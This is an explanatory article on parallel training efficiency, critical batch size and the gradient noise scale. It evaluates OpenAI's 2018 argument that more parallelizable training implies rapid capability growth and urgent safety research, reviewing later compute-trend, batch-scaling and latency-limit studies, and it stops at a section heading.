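# Parallel training efficiency, sudden rises in AI capability, and when safety research should begin

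## What is the argument that better parallel training makes safety research urgent?

Parallel training means spreading the computation that trains one AI model over many machines working at the same time. The further developers can spread it, the larger the model they can train in a reasonable number of weeks. On 14 December 2018, the AI company OpenAI published *How AI training scales*, a short post presenting a statistic that predicts how many machines a training run can use efficiently. The post ended with the argument that AI capabilities might rise rapidly within a few years, so research on making AI safe and using it responsibly was urgent. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, who wrote the post, published the mathematics and experiments the same month in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018).

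### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. A second function, the loss, measures how wrong the network's output is on a given example. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Shifting every parameter a little way against its entry lowers the loss. With θ for the parameters, G for the gradient and ε for the size of the move, the update is

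θ(new) = θ − εG

One such update is an optimization step. A training run is a long series of them.

The exact gradient is an average over all the data the model should learn from, and calculating it at every step would take far too much computation. Developers instead estimate it by averaging the gradients of a sample of examples, called a batch. The batch size is the number of examples in the sample (or, for language models, the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words). The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, so an update from a tiny batch is mostly noise. Once batches are very large, any two give almost the same gradient, and doubling their size again adds little.

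Training steps have to run one after another because the gradient is the slope of the loss at the current parameter values, and each update changes those values. Within a step, the gradient of one example does not depend on the gradient of another, so different machines can compute them at the same time. In data parallelism, each machine holds a copy of the model and computes the gradients for its share of the batch. The machines then pool their results and apply the same update to every copy. This method requires fast connections between the machines and is only worthwhile with large batches.

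Whether the better gradient estimates from larger batches are worth having depends on how they affect total computation and wall-clock time. Total computation, which researchers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP), determines the bill. Wall-clock time, the calendar time of the run, depends on the number of steps and the length of each. For example, a hypothetical run of 100,000 one-second steps, with batches of 1,000 examples, processes 100 million examples in about 28 hours. If the batch size and the number of machines both double, each step still takes one second. If the model then reaches the same loss in 50,000 steps, the run processes the same number of examples for the same cost but takes only 14 hours. If it still needs 100,000 steps, the run takes 28 hours and costs twice as much.

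As batches grow, training goes from using the extra computation efficiently to wasting much of it, and the critical batch size marks roughly where this change happens. McCandlish and colleagues point out that if a run cannot use enough machines at once, it may take too long to be practical, however much computation its developers can afford.

### The four claims

OpenAI's argument starts with the claim that harder tasks and better models keep training efficient at larger batch sizes. The evidence is the gradient noise scale, which measures how much the gradient varies between examples relative to its own size. It approximately predicted the largest useful batch size in image recognition, language modelling and video games. The useful batch size for the team game Dota 2 was more than 10,000 times that for Atari Pong. The noise scale also rose as a model improved during training, typically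 tenfold or more. OpenAI claimed only "preliminary indications" that stronger models have a higher noise scale than weaker ones on the same data. The forecast that future models would be "more parallelizable" is therefore an extrapolation, and OpenAI worded it conditionally.

The argument continues that larger batches let developers put more computation into a single run. If nobody will wait longer than a few months for a model, then past a certain point developers can add computation only by using more machines at once, and machines beyond the critical batch size are mostly wasted. OpenAI attributed the growth of training runs to the willingness to pay for them and the algorithmic ability to parallelize them, and considered the second harder to predict. It wrote of removing "one potential limit" to growth, a careful phrase because removing a limit enlarges training runs only where no other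 limit already holds them back.

The post offers much less support for the step from more computation to greater capability. OpenAI wrote that continued growth of training compute "highlights the possibility of rapid increases in AI capabilities over the next few years", and it also expected faster training to speed up research by shortening each experiment. The link between computation and performance comes from a study OpenAI had published seven months earlier, *AI and compute* (2018), which argued that more computation seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many domains at the time. The same study also listed important results that had needed very little computation. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models, used less computation than a 2015 speech-recognition system.

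Ben Garfinkel drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, he argued that if computing power had been growing faster than people thought, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would reach financial and physical limits sooner. This would imply a slowdown fairly soon, and disappointment with how far the field had come by then. He thought this was close to the default interpretation, since people usually treat fast-rising inputs in other sciences as bad news. He allowed that someone could counter it by independently estimating how much computation a human-level system requires and showing that this amount would become available before growth stalls, but he doubted that anyone could make every part of such an argument convincing.

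The last step in the argument is OpenAI's call for urgent work on safety and responsible use. Safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended, while research on responsible use concerns misuse, release decisions, policy and rules. In *AI and compute*, OpenAI had already called for work on both safety and malicious use to start "today", arguing that even a reasonable potential for rapid increases in capability was reason enough. This is a precautionary argument, so it can hold even if the probability of such increases is modest. But it also assumes that the research takes a long time and can't be sped up once the need is clear, which OpenAI didn't state in either text. If a few months of well-funded work were enough, fast progress would be no reason to begin early.

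### The growth rate behind the argument

The December post cited one figure from *AI and compute*, a 3.5-month doubling time for the computation used in the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original May 2018 wording, with a fitted doubling time of 3.43 months, and OpenAI later changed its text to 3.4. A doubling time of either 3.4 or 3.5 months means roughly a tenfold increase each year, and more than a 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and the study's publication. OpenAI had counted or estimated the operations used to train 15 well-known systems, aiming for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

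Later work found slower growth. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled data on 123 systems and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. For nearly the same years that OpenAI covered, their data give 3.7 months, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2, so they do not show that OpenAI had miscounted. Sevilla and colleagues prefer to explain the gap by a separate class of very large, expensively funded models that appeared in late 2015, which OpenAI had fitted to the same trend line as all other models, but they are not confident in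 this division.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has since repeated the exercise with more models. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data to May 2024, finds that growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018 and that compute has since grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year. This estimate excludes AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, which used most of their computation to simulate games and would change the shape of the whole curve if included. The newest figure, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is a fivefold increase each year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

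| Estimate | Period | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 large systems | 3.4 months | about 11× |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | largest runs | over 2 years | under 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2012–2022 | all milestone systems | 5.7 months | about 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | late 2015–2022 | large-scale systems only | 9.9 months | about 2.3× |
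| Epoch AI | 2018–2024 | ten largest at any time | about 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI | since 2020 | frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5× |

Over five years, the original doubling time of 3.5 months multiplies computation by about 145,000, while the revised fivefold annual increase multiplies it by about 3,100. Anyone who extrapolated the 2018 figure would have greatly overestimated the size of later training runs. The premise that computation grows quickly has held up better, since growth resumed after the pause that Lyzhov described and is still fast by the standard of almost any other technology. OpenAI also seems to have been right about how the growth would happen. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the main driver since 2018 has likely been the amount of hardware in each training cluster, which is what one would expect if developers kept finding ways to use more machines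 at once. This does not show whether larger batches made that possible.

### Rapid growth and discontinuous growth

OpenAI wrote of rapid increases but did not predict a discontinuity, which is a single advance far above the extrapolated trend. Researchers measure a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress arrived at once. Growth can be very fast without one. The usual vocabulary obscures this distinction, because writers on AI use "takeoff" for the passage from present systems to vastly more capable ones, and "slow takeoff" often means a smooth one. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects that smooth progress might well take less calendar time, because AI systems would be helping to produce more AI resources throughout.

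Two invented curves illustrate the difference. Both show the best score of any AI system on an imaginary test, rising from 10 to 80 over three years. The smooth curve doubles every year, as it did in earlier years. The stepped curve gains two points a year, also as before, except in month 30, when a single new model raises it from 15 to 79.

| Month | Smooth curve | Stepped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
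| 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 24 | 40 | 14 |
| 29 | 53 | 15 |
| 30 | 57 | 79 |
| 36 | 80 | 80 |

The step adds 64 points, which would take 32 years at the earlier pace. Suppose that a system scoring 40 is dangerous without safeguards that do not yet exist. That system arrives in month 24 on the smooth curve and in month 30 on the stepped one. In month 12, a forecaster looking at the smooth curve sees a score of 20 and a steady doubling, and correctly concludes that one year remains. If she were looking at the stepped curve in month 29, she would see a score of 15 rising by two points a year and conclude that more than twelve years remain, when the dangerous system is actually one month away.

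Someone preparing on the smooth curve has to start early. Research that takes three years has to begin when the best score is 5, an eighth of the dangerous level, and the systems may look harmless. But she can work out that start date from the trend, and as the dangerous level approaches she can test safeguards on systems almost as capable as the one she worries about. On the stepped curve she can do neither. The safeguards have to be ready before the new model exists, and the best system she can test them on scores 15. *Continuity assumptions* argues that while progress is continuous, overseers can notice that important variables are steepening and slow down or pause, but that at a true jump they usually cannot. It also warns that continuity does not solve the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

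Even a smooth rise in AI capability could be fast enough to worry about. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a rise to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one next to it but nobody would want to ski down. In the forecast it discusses, by Tom Davidson, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no sudden jump.

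Growth in training compute, even at OpenAI's original rate, is evidence for a steep rise in capability but not for a sudden one. An argument for a sudden rise needs another premise, for example that capability jumps when compute crosses certain thresholds, or that a gain in parallel efficiency would itself arrive all at once.

### What would test the argument

The claim about harder tasks and better models depends on measurements of whether the critical batch size keeps growing in models far larger than those of 2018, and of where the gains run out. Better parallelism would allow larger training runs now only if parallelism is the binding constraint, rather than money, chips, power or data. The prospect of rapid increases in capability depends on whether an efficiency gain steepens the capability curve or puts a step in it. How often such steps have occurred in the past is relevant, as is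 whether faster training could speed up AI research itself. Urgency depends on how the minimum time needed for research on safety and responsible use, even with ample staff, compares with how much warning the researchers will get.

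## How far can the training of one model be spread across machines before the gains run out?

How far data parallelism can shorten a training run depends on how much each step gains from a more accurate gradient. McCandlish and colleagues calculated this gain for a single step and tested whether the result held for whole training runs.

### From a noisy gradient to the critical batch size

Let G be the exact gradient and Gest the estimate from a batch of B random examples. Gest equals G on average, but its error on any particular batch depends on Σ, the covariance matrix of the gradient across single examples. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the gradient's components, and their sum is the trace, tr(Σ). Averaging over B examples divides these variances by B, so the expected squared error of Gest is tr(Σ)/B.

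For a move of size ε against the exact gradient, the loss is approximately

L(θ − εG) ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε²GᵀHG

The middle term is the improvement from going downhill. The last term is a penalty for curvature. H (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The penalty grows with the square of ε, so too large a step overshoots and can raise the loss. The best step size is εmax = |G|²/GᵀHG.

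With a noisy estimate, the average improvement from the slope stays the same, but random errors also push the parameters in useless directions and add to the curvature penalty:

average L(θ − εGest) ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Minimizing this over ε gives a shorter best step,

εbest = εmax / (1 + Bnoise/B), with Bnoise = tr(HΣ)/GᵀHG

and the expected fall in loss shrinks by the same factor, 1 + Bnoise/B. When the batch is a hundredth of Bnoise, a step achieves about 1% of the greatest possible improvement, and doubling the batch almost doubles that. When the batch equals Bnoise, a step achieves half. At ten times Bnoise it achieves 91%, and doubling the batch again only raises this to 95%.

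Calculating H for a large network costs too much. McCandlish and colleagues therefore made the assumption, which they call unrealistic, that the loss curves equally in every direction. H then cancels, leaving the simple noise scale:

Bsimple = tr(Σ)/|G|²

If tr(Σ) is 6,000 and |G|² is 2, for example, the noise scale is 3,000 examples. A batch of that size gives a gradient estimate whose expected squared error equals the squared length of the true gradient. Developers can measure the noise scale during data-parallel training with almost no extra computation. Each machine already computes a gradient from a small share of the batch, and noise makes these separate gradients longer, on average, than the pooled one. By comparing these lengths, developers can calculate both tr(Σ) and |G|².

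The formula also suggests when larger batches should become useful. As a model approaches the minimum of its loss, the gradient shrinks while the noise stays roughly constant, so the noise scale should rise during training. It should also be higher for complex tasks, whose examples have less in common with each other. The number of parameters cancels out of the formula, so McCandlish and colleagues expected larger models to have a higher noise scale only because they reach a lower loss.

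Getting from one step to a whole run takes one more simplification, which is to treat the noise scale as constant. If a run needs Smin steps with enormous batches, then at batch size B it needs

S = Smin(1 + Bnoise/B)

steps. The number of examples is E = S × B = Smin(B + Bnoise), which for very small batches approaches a minimum of Emin = Smin × Bnoise. It follows that S/Smin − 1 equals Bnoise/B, while E/Emin − 1 equals B/Bnoise. Multiplying the two gives

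(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is Emin/Smin, which researchers obtain by fitting this curve to real training runs. In the idealized case it equals the noise scale. A run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

### A worked example

Suppose a language model needs at least 10 trillion tokens to reach some target loss, and the critical batch size is 4 million tokens. The minimum number of steps is then 10 trillion divided by 4 million, or 2.5 million. If the critical batch size were 40 million tokens and the minimum amount of data stayed the same, the model would need at least 250,000 steps. The table is based on steps of one second whatever the batch size, on the assumption that the developer adds machines in proportion to the batch.

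| Critical batch | Batch used | Steps | Tokens processed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1 million | 12.5 million | 12.5 trillion | 145 days |
| 4 million | 4 million | 5 million | 20 trillion | 58 days |
| 4 million | 16 million | 3.1 million | 50 trillion | 36 days |
| 40 million | 1 million | 10.3 million | 10.3 trillion | 119 days |
| 40 million | 4 million | 2.8 million | 11 trillion | 32 days |
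| 40 million | 16 million | 0.9 million | 14 trillion | 10 days |

With the smaller critical batch, raising the batch size from 4 million to 16 million tokens takes four times as many machines and saves 22 days, but it multiplies the computation, and therefore the bill, by 2.5. No number of machines could finish the run in less than 29 days. With the larger critical batch, the 16-million-token run takes 10 days and costs little more than the minimum, and the shortest possible time falls to about three days. A larger critical batch mainly helps developers who already have enough machines to reach the smaller one. For a developer who can only afford enough machines for a batch of 1 million tokens, the run still takes 119 days, down from 145.

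### The 2018 experiments

To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained models for each of the tasks below at a wide range of batch sizes. They tuned the learning rate (the step size) separately for each batch size, because a rate that suits small batches would make large ones look worse than they are. For a series of target losses or game scores, they recorded how many steps and examples the fastest run at each batch size needed to reach each target, then fitted the tradeoff curve to the results. The curve fitted well in most cases. They measured the simple noise scale separately, from a single well-tuned run of each task.

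| Task | Unit | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing photos of house numbers | images | 40 | 2 |
| Classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) | images | 200 | 900 |
| Classifying house numbers (SVHN) | images | 500 | 4,000 |
| Classifying varied photos (ImageNet) | images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Atari games | frames | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
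| Dota 2, one against one | frames | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | frames | over 8 million (estimate) | 24 million |

These are averages over a training run. Early in training the critical batch sizes were much smaller, for example 1,000 images for ImageNet and 700 tokens for text. McCandlish and colleagues could not run the same kind of test for five-against-five Dota, because training such large agents at many batch sizes was impractical. As a lower bound, they took the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was already using.

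The noise scale predicts impressively well across a range this wide, but for any one task it is often wrong by a factor of five or ten in either direction, and McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for the pattern of errors. It is precise enough to show that Dota can be trained with far larger batches than Atari, but not much help to a developer choosing between batches of 4 million and 16 million tokens. In the example above, that choice makes the difference between processing 20 trillion tokens and 50 trillion. The units also make tasks awkward to compare, because a video game frame and a photograph contain different amounts of information, and successive frames are often nearly identical.

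Christopher Shallue and colleagues ran a large empirical study of the same subject at the same time, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018). Some earlier papers had reported that models trained with large batches did well on their training data but worse on new data. The theory of the noise scale cannot rule this out, because the derivation above concerns only the training loss. According to McCandlish and colleagues, Shallue's group found no evidence of such a gap once they had tuned the training settings properly. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) credits both McCandlish's and Shallue's groups with the basic finding that, past some batch size, the number of steps falls much more slowly than the batch grows.

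McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of three sizes, all using the LSTM, a design that predates the transformer. At the same loss, all three had about the same noise scale. The larger models reached a lower loss, and their noise scale rose as they did. This is the main evidence for the "preliminary indications" in OpenAI's post that stronger models can use larger batches. The noise scale for Dota was about a thousand times that for Atari, but training a Dota agent took far fewer than a thousand times as many steps. From this comparison, McCandlish and colleagues suggested that perhaps much of the extra computation for more powerful models would be parallelizable.

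### Measuring the limit directly

The noise scale became a practical tool, and the GPT-3 report mentions it. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) checked whether it is reliable, citing two reasons for doubt. First, the 2018 derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers of language models use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update according to its recent gradients. Second, the derivation assumes equal curvature in every direction, and nobody has shown that the simple noise scale stays close to the full one in large language models.

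They instead measured the critical batch size by trying different batch sizes partway through training. They continued training from saved copies of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two Allen Institute for AI language models with open training data, running each copy several times with a different batch size. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, the usual rule for Adam, and compared the losses after 2 billion more tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss was no more than 0.01 higher than that of any smaller batch size.

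The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly early in training and then flattened at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models looked similar, although one has seven times as many parameters. So the 2018 expectations that the critical batch size would grow during training and depend only weakly on model size held up in models much larger than those they were first based on.

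Merrill and colleagues calculated the noise scale for both models with the 2018 method and found that it underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. For the 7B model, it also didn't follow the critical batch size's trend over time. A developer who relied on it would have used far too few machines at once. The close match for text in the 2018 table therefore did not guarantee a close match for later language models.

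The data show a plateau, but its height is less certain. At a batch of 17 million tokens, a test of 2 billion tokens contains only about 120 steps, and the loss jumps after any change of batch size and takes time to recover. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test could produce larger estimates, so part of the flattening may come from the short test.

They also used the measurements to speed up training. Since the critical batch size is small at first, a run can begin with small batches and increase them later, which is called batch-size warmup. They trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, starting with batches of 1,024 documents and doubling the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They then trained it on another 50 billion tokens while reducing the learning rate to zero. The whole run took 43% fewer steps than one that stayed at 1,024 documents.

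| OLMo 1B run | Steps saved | Final training loss | Loss on question-answering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 documents throughout | 0% | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Warmup from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 documents throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The warmup run ended with a slightly lower training loss than the small-batch run and a slightly higher loss on the correct answers to standard test questions, so it saved steps with almost no harm to the model. The saving would be larger in a longer run, which would spend more of its tokens at the largest batch size. The third run used large batches from the start, which should have been harmful, but it saved 75% of the steps and its final training loss was only 0.002 above that of the small-batch run. That is within the tolerance of 0.01 that Merrill and colleagues used to define the critical batch size. The harm is clearer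 in the loss on the test questions. With one run of each kind, the table is good evidence that a 1B model tolerates batches of 17 million tokens for most of its training, and weaker evidence that the gradual start is necessary.

McCandlish and colleagues had tried a similar procedure on images of house numbers. Their theory predicted a saving of about 4%, but in some cases they measured a benefit too large for that prediction to explain.

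### The amount of data sets the limit

A stronger model is usually both larger and trained on more text, so researchers have to vary size and data separately to find out which raises the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, using transformers of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They define the critical batch size more strictly than the 2018 paper, as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. Perfect scaling means that doubling the batch halves the steps. On the 2018 tradeoff curve, this batch size is about a fifth of Emin/Smin. The absolute numbers in the two papers therefore differ, but their growth rates are comparable.

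When Zhang and colleagues increased parameters and data together, the critical batch size grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.47, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times the data, could use batches about three times as large. With every model trained on the same 3.07 billion tokens, the exponent dropped to 0.087, so a model ten times as large could use batches only 22% larger. They also kept one model at 302 million parameters and varied the data from about a quarter to four times the standard amount for its size. The critical batch size grew much as it had when parameters and data increased together. Almost all the growth in the first experiment therefore came from the additional data.

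They also offer a theoretical explanation. As networks become very wide, their training behaviour approaches a limit that doesn't depend on width, so the critical batch size should stop depending on width too. To study the effect of data, they analysed fitting a linear model by least squares and proved that, under certain conditions, the best batch size grows as a power of the amount of data. The exponent lies between 0 and ½ when noise is the main source of error. This makes the measured value plausible, though a linear model is much simpler than a transformer.

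Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), at the chip company Cerebras, reached the same conclusion in *Power Lines* with a different training setup. In hundreds of training runs, the critical batch size followed a power law in the amount of data and did not depend on model size. Zhang and colleagues had kept the learning rate constant and averaged the model's parameters over time, while the Cerebras team lowered the learning rate steadily to zero, as developers more commonly do. That makes the critical batch size harder to measure, because the schedule has to end exactly when the model reaches the target loss, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. The team therefore trained with several amounts of data at each batch size, fitted a curve of loss against data, and used it to estimate how much data each batch size would need to reach the target.

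This corrects the 2018 account of why better models can use larger batches. McCandlish and colleagues thought the reason was the models' lower loss, and Kaplan, one of them, later helped to fit a formula that predicted the critical batch size from the loss alone. Bergsma and colleagues found that such a formula works only if model size, or the ratio of data to model size, stays fixed. When one model trains for longer, it sees more data and its loss falls, so either could explain why its critical batch size rises. But a larger model can reach a lower loss with the same data, and in that case Zhang and colleagues found almost no increase in the critical batch size.

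Bergsma and colleagues conclude that a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text can be the best choice for developers in a hurry, because each step is quicker and the extra data raises the critical batch size.

### Where the 2018 tradeoff breaks down

Two papers from 2026 question the curve itself. In the 2018 formula, a smaller batch always needs less data to reach a given loss, so the most data-efficient batch is a single example. Schaipp points out that in practice, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data is well above one, and it grows with the amount of data. This optimal batch size is smaller than the critical batch size, which marks how far developers can trade data for speed.

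Measurements by Bergsma and colleagues suggest that the formula's error for small batches is minor. They trained a 610-million-parameter model on the same amount of text with different batch sizes, after tuning weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. The best batch size, 252 sequences of text, gave a loss of 2.563. Reducing it to 63 raised the loss only to 2.579, while increasing it to 8,064 raised the loss to 2.891. The formula is much more accurate for large batches, which is where a developer deciding how many machines to use needs it to be right.

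Schaipp proposes a replacement in which the loss is a constant plus three terms, which shrink as powers of model size, batch size and number of steps respectively. Because the number of steps has its own term, enlarging the batch can never fully make up for too few steps, which was also the most important feature of the old law. Fitted to 246 training runs, the new law gives an optimal batch size that grows as the amount of data to the power 0.57. It also reproduces the finding that the critical batch size changes with the amount of data and hardly at all with model size. Schaipp acknowledges that the law predicts the loss poorly for the smallest and largest amounts of data, and that on one of the two datasets the constant comes out at about zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict text perfectly.

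*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes, more radically, that the critical batch size no longer applies while the learning rate is held constant. Many recent developers raise the learning rate briefly at the start, hold it constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. Zhou and colleagues found that during the constant phase, small batches need less data than large ones to reach a high loss, as the 2018 formula predicts, but need more below some loss. They replace the critical batch size with a minimum batch size, below which a run cannot reach the target loss at all, and an optimal one that reaches it with the least data.

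The crossing may be partly due to how they ran the experiment. They trained at a single fixed learning rate with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, whereas the 2018 theory assumes the best learning rate for each batch size. Small batches need a lower learning rate to make progress late in training, so a shared rate puts them at a disadvantage. Both of the researchers' new quantities still increase as the loss falls, so even by their account, a run can make good use of larger batches as it progresses.

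### Are better models more parallelizable?

Zhang and colleagues' results give a critical batch size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for their 302-million-parameter model, where D is the amount of data in tokens. If the data grows tenfold, the critical batch size grows by a factor of 10^0.47, or about 3. The number of steps is the amount of data divided by the batch size, so it grows by a factor of about 3.4. Published exponents for the optimal batch size, some of which Schaipp collected from other groups, roughly indicate how much this growth could vary.

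| Fitted law | Exponent | Batch size with 10× data | Steps with 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues, optimal batch | 0.38 | 2.4× | 4.1× |
| Zhang and colleagues, critical batch | 0.47 | 3.0× | 3.4× |
| Schaipp, optimal batch | 0.57 | 3.7× | 2.7× |
| DeepSeek, optimal batch | 0.69 | 4.9× | 2.1× |

In every row, both the batch size and the number of steps increase. Suppose a run takes three months at its critical batch size. With ten times the data and the old batch size, it would take 30 months. Using the larger batch that Zhang and colleagues' law permits reduces this to about ten months, assuming each step takes the same time. Adding more machines would help a little but would be expensive. If the run is at the critical batch size in the 2018 sense, it already uses twice the minimum number of steps, and that minimum is 3.4 times the original run's. Even with unlimited machines,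 the larger run would need 1.7 times as many steps as the original and take about five months.

Developers can get past this limit only by making each training step faster or by changing the method, for instance by using optimizers that tolerate larger batches. Communication and latency between machines restrict how fast each step can be.

OpenAI's forecast was therefore right about the direction but too optimistic about the amount. Training runs for better models can use more machines at once because they use more data. But in language models, 100 times more data allows batches only about 10 times larger, so the run also needs about 10 times more sequential steps. The comparison between Atari and Dota had suggested that much more of the growth in data would go into larger batches. A larger model trained on the same data allows almost no additional parallelism, however much better it is.

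The exponent also comes from small experiments. The 302-million-parameter model was trained on at most about 25 billion tokens, so applying the law to 10 trillion tokens means extrapolating by a factor of 400. The law would give a critical batch size of about 30 million tokens at that scale. If the plateau that Merrill and colleagues observed is real and permanent, the critical batch size would stop growing well before reaching that size. They tried to derive the power law from their own measurements and found that it would follow if the critical batch size kept rising with the square root of the tokens processed so far, but they left open whether it does. If the critical batch size stays flat, ten times the data would eventually need close to ten times the steps.

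OpenAI's other claim, that harder tasks allow larger batches, has had less scrutiny. The later studies all trained language models to predict text, so they compare different amounts of data and different model sizes on essentially one task. Most of the evidence across tasks still comes from the 2018 table, and its most striking entry, five-against-five Dota, is the one that McCandlish and colleagues had to estimate.

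## How much larger could a training run become if parallelism improved?

Larger runs need more optimization steps, so they can finish in the same number of months only if each step gets shorter. Splitting the batch across more machines shortens each step until each machine has too few examples to keep it busy. After that, developers have to split the model itself. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a training run could become before this stops working.

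### Four ways to divide the work

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large matrices of parameters and passes the result to the next layer. Data parallelism splits only the batch. Tensor parallelism cuts the matrices inside a layer into blocks and gives each chip a block. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips and sends the batch through them in small portions, as on an assembly line. In sparse models, layers contain several alternative sub-networks ("experts"), and each token passes through only one or a few of them. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips.

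Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that this list is complete, because developers can split a single matrix multiplication only along the data or along the matrix, and can send separate multiplications to separate chips only by layer or by expert. Large clusters work best with a mixture of these methods. In a simplified calculation that counts only network traffic, the way to use 16 times as many chips with the least traffic is to double the data and pipeline parallelism and quadruple the tensor parallelism.

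Each training step still has to wait for the previous update, and each layer within a step has to wait for the output of the layer before it. A pipeline keeps every chip busy, but it doesn't reduce the time a token takes to pass through the layers.

### When chips start waiting for data

Dividing the work among more chips gives each chip a smaller piece, and chips run less efficiently on small pieces. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. It reaches full speed only if it reuses each number many times, which requires matrices of roughly 900 rows and columns. The links between chips are much slower than this memory, and each chip has to send and receive more as developers divide the work further, so utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run uses, eventually falls.

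Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to split a given model across a given cluster. For three-month training runs on H100s, utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once runs exceed about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 7 × 10^28 FLOP for sparse ones.

Developers can go past this point, but each added chip contributes less computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilization would typically decline with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A developer would then need 22 to 32 times as many chips to get ten times the computation in the same period.

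### The latency barrier

Latency sets a harder limit, because adding chips does not reduce it. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes a few microseconds to start and finish, and so does a message between chips.

Let L be the number of layers and t the minimum time for one multiplication, including communication. In the simplified model, each layer performs two multiplications in sequence, and each step goes through all the layers once forwards and once backwards. A step therefore takes at least 4Lt.

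Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 "Chinchilla" study, that a model with N parameters makes the best use of computation with about 20N tokens. With a batch size of B, the run has 20N/B steps and lasts at least

T = 4Lt × 20N/B = 80NLt/B

Solving for N gives the largest model that anyone could train in time T:

N = (B/L) × (T/80t)

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N².

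By default, they assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, three months of training and a latency of 9 microseconds. They measured about half of this latency on a single chip and added a similar amount for the network. Each step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which leaves time for about 2.2 billion steps. The largest possible model under these assumptions has about 430 trillion parameters and is trained on 8.6 quadrillion tokens with about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

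If developers could double the useful batch without adding layers, the model could have twice as many parameters. It would also need twice as much data, so the largest possible run would quadruple. Halving the latency or doubling the time allowed would have the same effect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology like today's could cut latency by about tenfold at most, which would make the largest possible run a hundred times larger.

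The result depends heavily on how the useful batch size grows. In the standard calculation, batch size and depth grow at about the same rate, so their ratio stays fixed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also give a version of the formula in which they grow at different rates. The table applies this version to the batch-size findings discussed earlier. In every case, depth grows slowly as models get larger.

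| Growth of the useful batch | Largest three-month run |
|---|---|
| Stays at 17 million tokens, the plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured | about 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Keeps pace with depth (standard case) | 2 × 10^31 |
| Grows as data to the power 0.47 (Zhang and colleagues) | about 2 × 10^33 |
| Grows as training compute to the power 0.33 (DeepSeek) | 3 × 10^36 |

A run of the size in the last row would take more energy than the world uses in a year. The run based on Zhang and colleagues' law is more plausible, but it would require about 80 quadrillion tokens, over three million times as many as they used to measure the exponent. In both cases some other limit would stop developers long before latency did. But if the plateau is real, the latency barrier is a few times lower than the standard estimate.

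### Why the real limits may be lower

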